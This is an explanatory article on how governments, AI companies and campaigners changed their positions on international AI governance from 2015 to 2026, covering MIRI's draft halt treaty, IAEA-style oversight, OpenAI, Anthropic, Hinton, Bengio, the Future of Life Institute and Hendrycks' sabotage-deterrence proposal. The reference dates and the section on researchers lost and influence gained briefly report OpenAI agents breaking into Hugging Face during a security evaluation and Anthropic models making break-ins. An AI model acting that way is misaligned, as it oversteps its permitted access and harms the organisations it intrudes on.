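# How governments, companies and campaigners changed their positions on international AI governance, 2015–2026

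## What counts as a change of stance, and how to explain one

International AI governance is the set of agreements, institutions and shared rules through which states try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. In 2015 only a small number of researchers studied it. By 2026 governments had held several summits on it, the United Nations had opened a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and campaigners were circulating draft treaties. Over those years many of the governments, companies and campaigners involved changed what they asked for. Some first called for international oversight and later spoke of a race that their own country had to win. Others moved towards supporting a treaty to stop AI development, and a few left a position and later returned to it.

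A stance is what an actor asks governments to do about advanced AI, domestically and internationally. An actor's actions count towards its stance as much as its statements do. Most of the argument is about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work).

### The main positions

The most restrictive position is the halt treaty, in which states agree to stop development towards superintelligence, with verification and enforcement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, set out a detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and condensed it in a *Summary* (2026). Under the draft, the United States and China would sign first and ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point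 operations (FLOP, the number of arithmetic steps that training takes). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than ten times that, so the limit is below what companies have already used. If all else failed, signatories could use force against a facility that was building superintelligence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several other draft treaties and records the usual objection, that states will not ratify such a treaty in the short or medium term and would do better with voluntary codes and standards.

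An IAEA-style body would let development continue under inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna was founded under a statute that opened for signature in October 1956. Its role is to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and to check that whatever it safeguards does not serve a military purpose. These checks rest on consent, because the statute alone covers only what the agency supplies or supervises and what states ask it to cover. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty goes further and requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022), but it does not require the recognised nuclear powers to do so. That gap would matter a great deal for AI, because inspectors would most need to visit the states with the most advanced programmes.

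The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes the work as a yearly cycle. Staff gather information about a state and compare it with what the state has declared, then plan and carry out inspections and draw a formal conclusion. Inspectors who find a breach tell the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board must call on the state to correct the breach and report it to the UN Security Council. The agency's own penalties are mild. It can cut off aid, ask for materials back and suspend membership rights.

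The International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-nation Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations in June 2025 but reported it to the Security Council only in September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions, according to Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). At the time of the vote, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed.

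OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, with the right to inspect systems, demand audits and restrict deployment. The paper also suggested an agreed limit on how fast capability could grow each year, a form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. A week earlier, Altman had asked Congress for licensing, which would require developers to get official permission for certain models. The business site Quartz reported both proposals and thought the IAEA's mixed record offered little reassurance.

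Scholars have objected too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists their complaints that AI moves faster than institutions do, that private firms play a leading part in it, and that nothing has produced agreement on the danger as Hiroshima did. Belfield (2025) gives a decent reply to some of this in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, while many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, so an inspector would have few companies to check. The reply holds only as long as the strongest models need enormous data centres, and Belfield concedes that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the case. MIRI has the same worry, which is why its draft restricts research as well as chips.

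In a democratic coalition, which is a narrower club, allied democracies would lead in AI together and set terms for everyone else. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for this in 2024. *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, quoted his plan and attacked it as a race that only machines could win. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that members share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. He hopes the whole world will eventually join the coalition.

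A government in the national-lead position aims first to keep its own country ahead of its rivals. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, released on 23 July 2025 (Ford 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*), opens with a race for "global dominance" and presents allies mainly as customers for American technology. A government can hold this position and still work through international bodies. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* quotes the plan's advice to use diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to promote American approaches. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets remarks to the UN Security Council by Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, as showing a different tactic, a resolve to shrink the role of such bodies.

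Some actors reject special AI rules. They hold that existing regulators can deal with AI under ordinary law on fraud, liability or medical devices. An actor can hold this view about some models and not others. In its 2023 text, for example, OpenAI proposed exempting everything below its threshold from licences and audits, arguing that systems at the time carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies.

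These positions can overlap. Belfield treats domestic regulation, an international agency, a chip agreement and a joint project of the United States and its allies as parts that could support one another. A few proposals fit none of the five. One is an international monopoly on advanced AI research, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) traces to early American plans for atomic energy.

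### Rules at home and rules between states

An actor can change its position on what a government should require of companies within its borders without changing its position on what states should agree with each other, and vice versa.

Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In the same speech, he said that policy frameworks that safeguard the public are necessary to earn its trust, and he backed a national framework and sector-specific rules. He did not oppose all AI regulation, though someone who heard only the quoted sentence would think he did.

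Anthropic changed its position on domestic regulation, but its international position stayed much the same, at least up to June 2026. In 2025 the company supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures. By June 2026 Amodei wanted mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block releases. On international policy, he had called for a coalition of democracies in 2024. After the Paris summit of February 2025, Anthropic complained that the need for democracies to keep the lead in AI deserved more attention, and the 2026 essay called for a coalition again.

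| Actor | Rules at home | Arrangements between states |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Licences for large models | IAEA-style body for superintelligence |
| MIRI, November 2025 | National agency to enforce research limits | Halt treaty, with the US and China first |
| Kratsios, February 2026 | National framework and sector rules | No global governance; export of American AI |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Compulsory testing, power to block release | Coalition of democracies |

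In the United States, positions on domestic regulation must be divided further into positions on federal and state rules. Preemption is a federal law or order that overrides the states' AI laws. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Google asking for it and OpenAI warning that state rules could burden companies and weaken national security. A request for preemption is, by itself, little evidence of how strict a company wants federal law to be. The company might want one strict federal law instead of fifty state laws, or no law at all.

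### Four tests for a claimed shift

A change of stance requires two positions on the same question. OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international authority and its later complaint about state laws address different questions, so the contrast between them doesn't show a reversal. It is fairer to compare Altman's request for licensing with the "voluntary partnership" between government and industry that OpenAI later proposed, since both concern what Washington should require of developers. On that question, OpenAI does appear to have moved to a weaker request.

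Conditional positions are harder to judge. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody understood the risks well enough to write good law, so Anthropic asked for transparency first and left binding rules for later. If an actor says in advance what would change its request, and that then happens, it can change the request without changing its reasoning. Amodei sets a similar condition in the 2026 essay, where he says he may want harsher measures than he now proposes if models come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material.

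One test of a change of stance is whether actions followed the words. Lobbying, votes, spending, signatures and model releases all count, though some demand far more of the actor than others. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that the United States joined 91 countries and organisations in signing the Delhi Declaration, a year after staying out of the Paris statement. The signature is weak evidence of a softening, even if it looks like one next to Kratsios's speech, because a summit declaration carries no penalties and Washington could sign it without giving up any policy. Similarly, Anthropic's stated intention to put substantial money behind its 2026 proposals remains a promise until the company spends it.

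A position can shift through a change of mind, when the same people come to a different view, or a change of personnel, when different people take over. The Trump administration's repeal of its predecessor's limits on AI exports was a change of personnel, so it would be odd to ask what had persuaded "the United States". At companies, often some people leave and others stay. Of the three people who wrote OpenAI's 2023 text, Sutskever left in 2024 while Altman stayed on as chief executive.

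A proposed cause must come before the change of stance, and early enough for people to have acted on it. Donald Trump signed an order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" on 23 January 2025, three days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. R1 can hardly explain the order, which the election explains well enough. The full Action Plan, which Ernest Chiang reproduces on his website, cites the order, but it came six months later, so R1 could still have influenced it.

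### Candidate causes and stated reasons

Six causes come up again and again, and each should leave somewhat different traces.

- New evidence about capability or danger should move people whose interests differ, and do so soon after the evidence appears.
- When an earlier plan has failed, the actor usually has to admit it. Such admissions are embarrassing, which makes them more believable.
- An election can replace the people in charge. It can also change what everyone else thinks they can get, so companies may adjust their requests before the new government has done anything.
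- Commercial position should show in the details: a company's requests follow its own products, costs and customers.
- A rival's progress should matter most to actors who already think in terms of a race, and less to those who want a halt.
- The audience addressed may account for a difference that is no shift at all. The check is to compare what an actor told two audiences in the same month.

Actors usually explain their own changes of stance. Amodei cites new evidence, above all Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose cybersecurity abilities, he says, convinced him that binding rules could no longer wait. Such a statement deserves weight because the speaker knows things about the decision that outsiders do not, and because others can hold him to a reason he has given in public. But people choose public reasons partly to persuade, and they may leave out another reason that mattered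 just as much or be wrong about their own motives.

A stated reason is evidence, and we can test it by checking what else should be true if it were the real one. One test is whether the evidence the actor cites was new or had already been available for, say, two years. Another is whether the actor applies the same reason where it is inconvenient. For example, an actor who cites national security against state regulation should also accept security rules that cost it money. Dismissing a stated reason because the actor benefits is as common a mistake as accepting it untested. A company may profit from a rule it sincerely believes in, so the profit alone does not show that it was the motive.

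### An invented example

Brackwater AI and the events described here are invented. In 2024 the company's chief executive asks parliament to require a licence for every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An election in November 2025 brings in a government hostile to regulation, and in January 2026 a rival releases a strong, cheap model. In March 2026 the chief executive says on television that AI urgently needs regulation. That same month, her lobbyists send officials a memo asking them to raise the threshold to 10²⁷ FLOP, a level no Brackwater model comes near. They argue that the current threshold now covers harmless systems.

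In both 2024 and 2026, the question is which models need a licence at home. Brackwater's answer on television seems not to have changed, but under its lobbying memo the company would not need any licences. The lobbying is the better guide to the company's stance because it is meant to change the law. New management does not explain the change, since the same chief executive is in charge throughout.

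Suppose a court case then turns up a first draft of the memo from September 2025, before both the election and the rival's model. Neither event can have started the change, though either may have encouraged the company to go through with it. Brackwater's own next model, due in spring 2026, would have crossed the old threshold, which suggests that the company changed its stance because of its commercial position. The reason given in the memo may also be true, because compute thresholds are only a stand-in for capability, and regulators intend them to rise over time, as Belfield notes. It would help to know whether the lobbyists offered another way to catch dangerous models, such as a test of what a model can do. If they didn't, the commercial explanation is stronger but still not certain.

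### Reference dates

Seven events serve as fixed points for the timing test.

- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- November 2024: Donald Trump wins the US presidential election.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the model.
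- February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- July 2026: OpenAI agents break into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and Anthropic discloses break-ins by its own models.

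## MIRI: from alignment research to a treaty halting AI development

MIRI now asks states to stop development towards superintelligence, but it began by trying to speed that development up. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals, so they wanted smarter-than-human AI to arrive as soon as possible. Yudkowsky then studied how to give such a system human values and concluded that the assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to what is now called alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

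In its timeline, MIRI describes 2006 to 2012 mainly as a period of community building. Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts on reasoning and decision theory that led to the forum LessWrong. The institute took its present name in 2013 and concentrated on "agent foundations", meaning basic mathematical problems that bear on alignment. By 2017 its leaders were more worried that smarter-than-human AI might come fairly soon, and they added a second, engineering-heavy research programme. MIRI (2017) told donors that its mission was to ensure that the technology "has a positive impact on the world". It later reported receiving just over $2.5 million from 358 contributors.

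The engineering programme lasted about three years. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI scaled its research back and spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

### The decision of 2023

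In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, under an international agreement with real enforcement. According to Harlan Stewart, who edits MIRI's newsletter, the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House briefing. MIRI changed its strategy during 2023. Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive that autumn, announced the change in January 2024, saying that policy and communications would probably now rank above research. MIRI's policy aim was an agreement between the major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it away from malicious or careless hands.

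Bourgon started from MIRI's long-held view that alignment research was more promising than a halt, because getting states to agree on a halt and enforce it seemed so obviously difficult. By 2023 MIRI's leaders had lost most of their hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. The outlook worsened with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were more impressive than some of the staff had expected and suggested that dangerous systems might need few or no further advances in algorithms.

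Meanwhile, political action began to look a little more promising. The public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted, and Bourgon thought their responses "pretty reasonable". He pointed to the reception of the TIME article, public warnings from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a statement on extinction risk that the heads of leading AI companies had signed. He had also attended a Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

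Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work. Arguing that a treaty would be hard to achieve therefore does little to rebut him. A critic would have to show that alignment research had better prospects than MIRI thought.

The announcement also gave the results of a staff poll from autumn 2023 on when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would arrive. The median answer was 9 years, and the majority said less than ten. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one researcher who said 52. Nine years is not long for a field whose leading institute had just given up on its main programme, but the poll did not measure how hard alignment is, and someone who shared the forecast could still want to spend that time on research.

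At least one colleague wanted MIRI to stay with research. In a footnote to the announcement, the colleague accepted a short-term push for regulation but argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term. The colleague also wanted more staff for empirical work and more work on safety standards, and expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from regulation over the next one to three years.

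### From outreach to a draft agreement

In the communications strategy it published in 2024, MIRI named policymakers as its main audience and said it aimed to "shatter" the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people treat as politically acceptable. It also asked governments and AI companies to install an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to shut down AI development if they later decided to. This was a milder request, because a government could agree to it without yet believing in the danger.

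A new Technical Governance Team worked on what such an off switch would involve. It had two members in April 2024, and Stewart reported plans for five to eight by the end of the year. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the team compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In the first three, one country gains control over AI development everywhere, today's light regulation continues, or countries hold each other back through sabotage and deterrence. The team judged that all three carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe and favoured the fourth, an off switch followed by an internationally coordinated halt.

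Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and its endorsers included the economist Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. MIRI (2025) conceded that reviewers were often polarised. MIRI spent far more producing and promoting the book than it earned back.

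A draft treaty appeared on the book's website at the same time, and the governance team expanded it into the agreement of November 2025. MIRI (2025) called the result "first-of-its-kind", but *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already presented a draft treaty for a global moratorium, drawing on another proposal from 2023.

### How the draft agreement would work

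The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could carry out smaller runs freely.

MIRI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the upper limit, so nobody could train another model on that scale. People could keep using R1 itself, because the limits apply to new training. A run a tenth of that size, 4 × 10²³ FLOP, could go ahead with approval, and inspectors would check that it used only methods from a permitted list. To avoid oversight altogether, a developer would have to use less than 1/400 of the computation that went into training R1.

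These limits would weaken if research into algorithms continued. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The following figures apply that rate to R1.

| Years of further research | Training needed to match R1 (FLOP) | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 1 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 2 | 4.4 × 10²³ | Approval and monitoring |
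| 5 | 1.6 × 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| 6 | 5.5 × 10²¹ | Free |

Within six years, then, anyone could train a model as capable as R1 without telling the authorities. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. MIRI says restricting research is normally a bad idea, but it expects that without this ban, inspectors would one day have to monitor consumer computers. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments could enforce the ban by interviewing them, protecting whistleblowers and using intelligence services. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal.

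The research ban looks like the hardest part to enforce, because researchers can develop new ideas without a data centre that inspectors could visit. Progress also comes in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years' progress. It accepts that a wholly different approach to AI could need far less computing and make the thresholds ineffective.

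Monitoring chips is more practical, because they are expensive and specialised and frontier training takes thousands of them. Member states would first locate existing chips using supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence work and inspections, then track every new chip from production onwards. Any set of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access to tell whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do some of this checking.

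Some readers object that states need not search for old chips, because new ones will soon outnumber them. MIRI replies that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which adding monitored chips does not reduce. China and the United States would also each assume that the other was hiding chips, so voluntary registration would satisfy neither.

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each could verify compliance with its own intelligence services. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped but left everyone else free to continue, the next competitor might need a couple of years. The draft therefore relies on export controls to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from states outside the agreement. If a state or group still worked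 towards superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project, using force only as a last resort.

MIRI acknowledges that its proposed treaty has considerable drawbacks. The United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could misuse the monitoring of chips and researchers for authoritarian ends. MIRI responds to the last point by arguing that the present course would probably leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison is fair for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would be accepting the surveillance for very little benefit.

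Because the draft leaves existing chips in place, a country that withdrew could also resume training quickly. Dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them might delay such a country by a decade or more, but MIRI chose the milder version as a compromise between safety and what governments might accept.

The halt could last for decades, though MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods work. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, think people should not attempt alignment until they have found ways to enhance human intelligence.

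### MIRI in 2026

On its website, MIRI now says that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved alignment. This goes further than its draft, which would let developers train smaller models and build narrow applications.

In MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), Alana Horowitz Friedman and Rob Bensinger reported that MIRI had published an article that spring in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, asking the US government to lead a global halt to AI development. MIRI had also started a daily news service called AI StopWatch, and its governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop. Anthropic had just said that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and MIRI asked readers to take the opportunity to press their representatives for an international halt. To address doubts that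 Beijing would take part, MIRI has also compiled a memo of Chinese statements since 2017 that it takes as signs of willingness.

MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, and its median budget for 2026 was $8 million. Of that, $3.2 million was for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, which now includes most of the governance work. The communications team had about seven full-time members, counting Yudkowsky and Soares, and planned to hire more. MIRI still did a small amount of alignment research in-house.

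Funding for this work was uneven. MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, in December 2025, raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant. In early 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together these roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

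### Testing the explanation

MIRI's view of the danger from AI has barely changed since about 2003. *The Problem* (2024) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, and the book makes the same case at greater length. MIRI's proposed remedy did change. Before 2023 it mostly addressed technical people who might do alignment research, so its call for a treaty halting AI development was a new demand on governments rather than a reversal of an earlier one.

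Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon were all at MIRI before and after the shift, so it was a change of mind rather than of staff. Bourgon was promoted from within, and most of the communications staff joined after MIRI had made the decision.

The dates support some of the stated reasons better than others. Soares gave up on the main research programme in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT and more than two before GPT-4, so neither model can explain why MIRI lost faith in its research, though both may have confirmed that judgement. For the next two years MIRI was pessimistic about alignment but still had no political strategy. The public reaction in 2023 was new, and it best explains why MIRI turned to governments when it did.

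Readers' response to the TIME article cannot explain why Yudkowsky himself called for a moratorium, since he did so in the article, before he could have known what that response would be. He probably changed his position first, and the response then persuaded MIRI to follow. MIRI was slow to change. As late as 29 November 2023, Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023) introduced it to the Senate as a body that studies technical challenges.

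Money does not explain the change well. At the end of 2024 MIRI said it did not know how many of its alignment research donors would also fund communications and policy, and warned that it might have to scale back drastically. The large gifts came two years after it announced the change. MIRI also had to say publicly that its main work had not succeeded, and few organisations would invent such a failure to please donors.

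It is also unclear whether any evidence could change the diagnosis. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers almost no empirical support. They have a stake in the answer because they work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. In 2024, a reader of the communications strategy had made a similar complaint to MIRI, adding that Yudkowsky lacked a good record of predicting AI progress. Another reader replied that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it, just as the climate in 2100 is easier to predict than the weather in two months. That works for climate because physicists have tested their models against past data, but nobody has comparable data on superintelligence.

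### Researchers lost and influence gained

When Bourgon announced the new strategy, one reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research. Bourgon had already given his main answer in the announcement, where he argued that research was even less likely than the political effort to work in time. He also argued that early groundwork could matter later, for example after a serious but survivable AI disaster, and promised that alignment research would continue.

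The research did continue, on a much smaller scale. An employee later explained that MIRI's leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, so the critic was right about MIRI's own research. It is harder to know whether the change discouraged researchers elsewhere, because someone who left the field in 2024 may have been influenced by MIRI's announcement or may have reached the same view of the odds independently.

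MIRI's political work was slow to show results. At the end of 2024 a reader complained that MIRI's annual review contained hardly anything it had done that year, and an employee answered that much of the effort had gone into hiring and preparation. By late 2025 Bourgon had testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and several members of the US Congress had told MIRI that the book influenced their thinking. This is MIRI's own account, and politicians can praise a book without committing themselves to any policy.

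In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held an online forum on AI as an existential threat, where he said that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of it. By September, he and Representative Greg Casar had announced legislation to ban superintelligence and work towards an international ban, and the British MP Alex Sobel had introduced a similar bill. Miotti reports both in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He runs ControlAI, which has been circulating its own draft bill in Congress. He credits much of the new attention to an Anthropic employee's resignation and to the OpenAI agents that broke into another company that summer. MIRI helped make the demand familiar, but its influence is hard to separate from that of these events.

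Neither bill would bind another country, and the United States and China have not agreed to halt AI development. The colleague who wrote the dissenting footnote expected little from regulation within one to three years, and that forecast has so far held for the treaty.

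## Researchers and campaigners who changed their demands

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent most of their careers building the kind of AI that MIRI feared. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's language models. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio began asking governments to intervene. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, and Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, had worried about the technology for longer, and they mainly changed the remedy they proposed.

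### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton left Google in spring 2023, at 75, after ten years there, so that he could talk about the danger of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. He told the New York Times, which published the news on 1 May, that he had once expected AI to take 30 to 50 years or more to become smarter than people, but no longer did. In interviews that month he said digital systems might learn in a better way than brains do. His reason was that thousands of copies of a model can each train on different data and then pool what they learn, while people must pass on knowledge slowly, through language.

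Hinton had been uneasy about AI for years before he left Google. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) quotes his remark, from a New Yorker article of November 2015, that there is no "good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence". In the same article he expected machines more intelligent than people no earlier than 2070, and admitted that he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". He therefore already accepted the argument about control, and the new models changed his view of how soon it would matter. The dates fit, since GPT-4 came out only weeks before he left.

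Hinton left a senior job at Google, though at an age when most people have retired, and he gained a much larger audience. His demands were modest at first. He wanted far more money and effort to go into research on how to control AI, but he did not sign the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and in May he told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic". In October 2025, however, he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. His reasons for leaving Google do not explain this change, because he already feared extinction when he called a pause unrealistic. He may have become more hopeful that governments would act, or he may have signed without expecting them to.

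### Yoshua Bengio

In January 2016 Bengio told MIT Technology Review that people were overestimating how far AI had come. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and many other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. He asked for national and international regulation, more safety research, and work on defences against dangerous AI. He had also signed the pause letter.

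Bengio described the change in a blog post that August. He had known the arguments about losing control of AI for years, and had read Stuart Russell's book on the subject, but had not let them affect his work. ChatGPT's capabilities, rather than any new argument, made the concern harder to put off. He suspected that he had looked away earlier because it is painful to think that one's life's work might do harm.

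After the Bletchley summit, the British government chose Yoshua Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not set out his own demands. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI without goals of its own. These posts gave him influence and funding. They cannot have caused his change of mind, which came earlier, but they might make it harder for him to reverse it.

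LeCun had the same expertise and saw the same models, but did not become alarmed. He worked at the time for Meta, whose leaders did not sign the extinction statement of May 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). His employer may have influenced him, but he may also have sincerely disagreed on technical grounds, because he doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence at all. Either way, the evidence of 2023 was not strong enough to persuade every expert who looked at it.

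### The Future of Life Institute

The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In January 2017 it held a conference at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed on 23 principles for AI, including that developers "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" and that superintelligence should serve all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were among those who endorsed the principles, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the endorsers kept to them.

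In March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 was released, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories "to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute asked governments to "institute a moratorium" if the laboratories would not pause. No leading laboratory did. In the letter, the signatories, who included Elon Musk, quoted the Asilomar principle that advanced AI needs careful planning and complained that no such planning was taking place, in effect admitting that the voluntary approach had failed.

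Signatories of the October 2025 statement, which was not addressed to any particular laboratory, asked for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely and "strong public buy-in".

| Text | Scope | Duration | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | General conduct of AI research | No end date | None |
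| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Public and verifiable pause, or else a government moratorium |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree and the public consents | A prohibition, with no enforcer named |

The 2025 statement is stricter than the pause letter in some ways and looser in others. The pause letter would have stopped models that companies now sell as routine products, whereas the 2025 statement leaves developers free to build anything short of superintelligence. But the statement's restriction would last much longer, and it shifts the burden of proof to the developers. The statement doesn't define when a training run becomes a step towards superintelligence, which is the hardest part. MIRI's draft treaty, which would limit computation, is one attempt to fill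 that gap.

The failure of the institute's earlier requests and the speed of AI progress after ChatGPT explain the shift better than a change of personnel or a need for money. Tegmark led the institute throughout. Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had given it tokens worth about $665 million in 2021, two years before the letter.

### Dan Hendrycks and deterrence by sabotage

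On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that Hendrycks runs, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. The statement was meant to "open up discussion", according to its preamble (quoted in DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). Hendrycks told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*).

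The sentence contained no policy proposals, which is partly why so many rivals could sign it. Hendrycks went further in the press release, saying that the problem "will require global action" and citing the world's success in cooperating to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

He still used the nuclear comparison in March 2025, but now drew on deterrence more than cooperation. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They named their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

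Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state trying to build superintelligence before anyone else threatens its rivals, because it could dominate them if it succeeds and keeps control, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. The rivals therefore have reason to disable the project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to act when AI systems take over AI research completely. They imagine 10,000 copies of a program that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year.

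The rivals' options form a ladder, and each step is more visible and more dangerous than the one before:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the model or its training data.
3. Open cyberattacks hit the cooling or power supply of data centres.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

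The authors think defence would be impractical. Burying a large data centre could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, cost several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A government that understands this should expect its project to fail and not begin. The authors say this deterrence does not require lengthy treaty negotiations.

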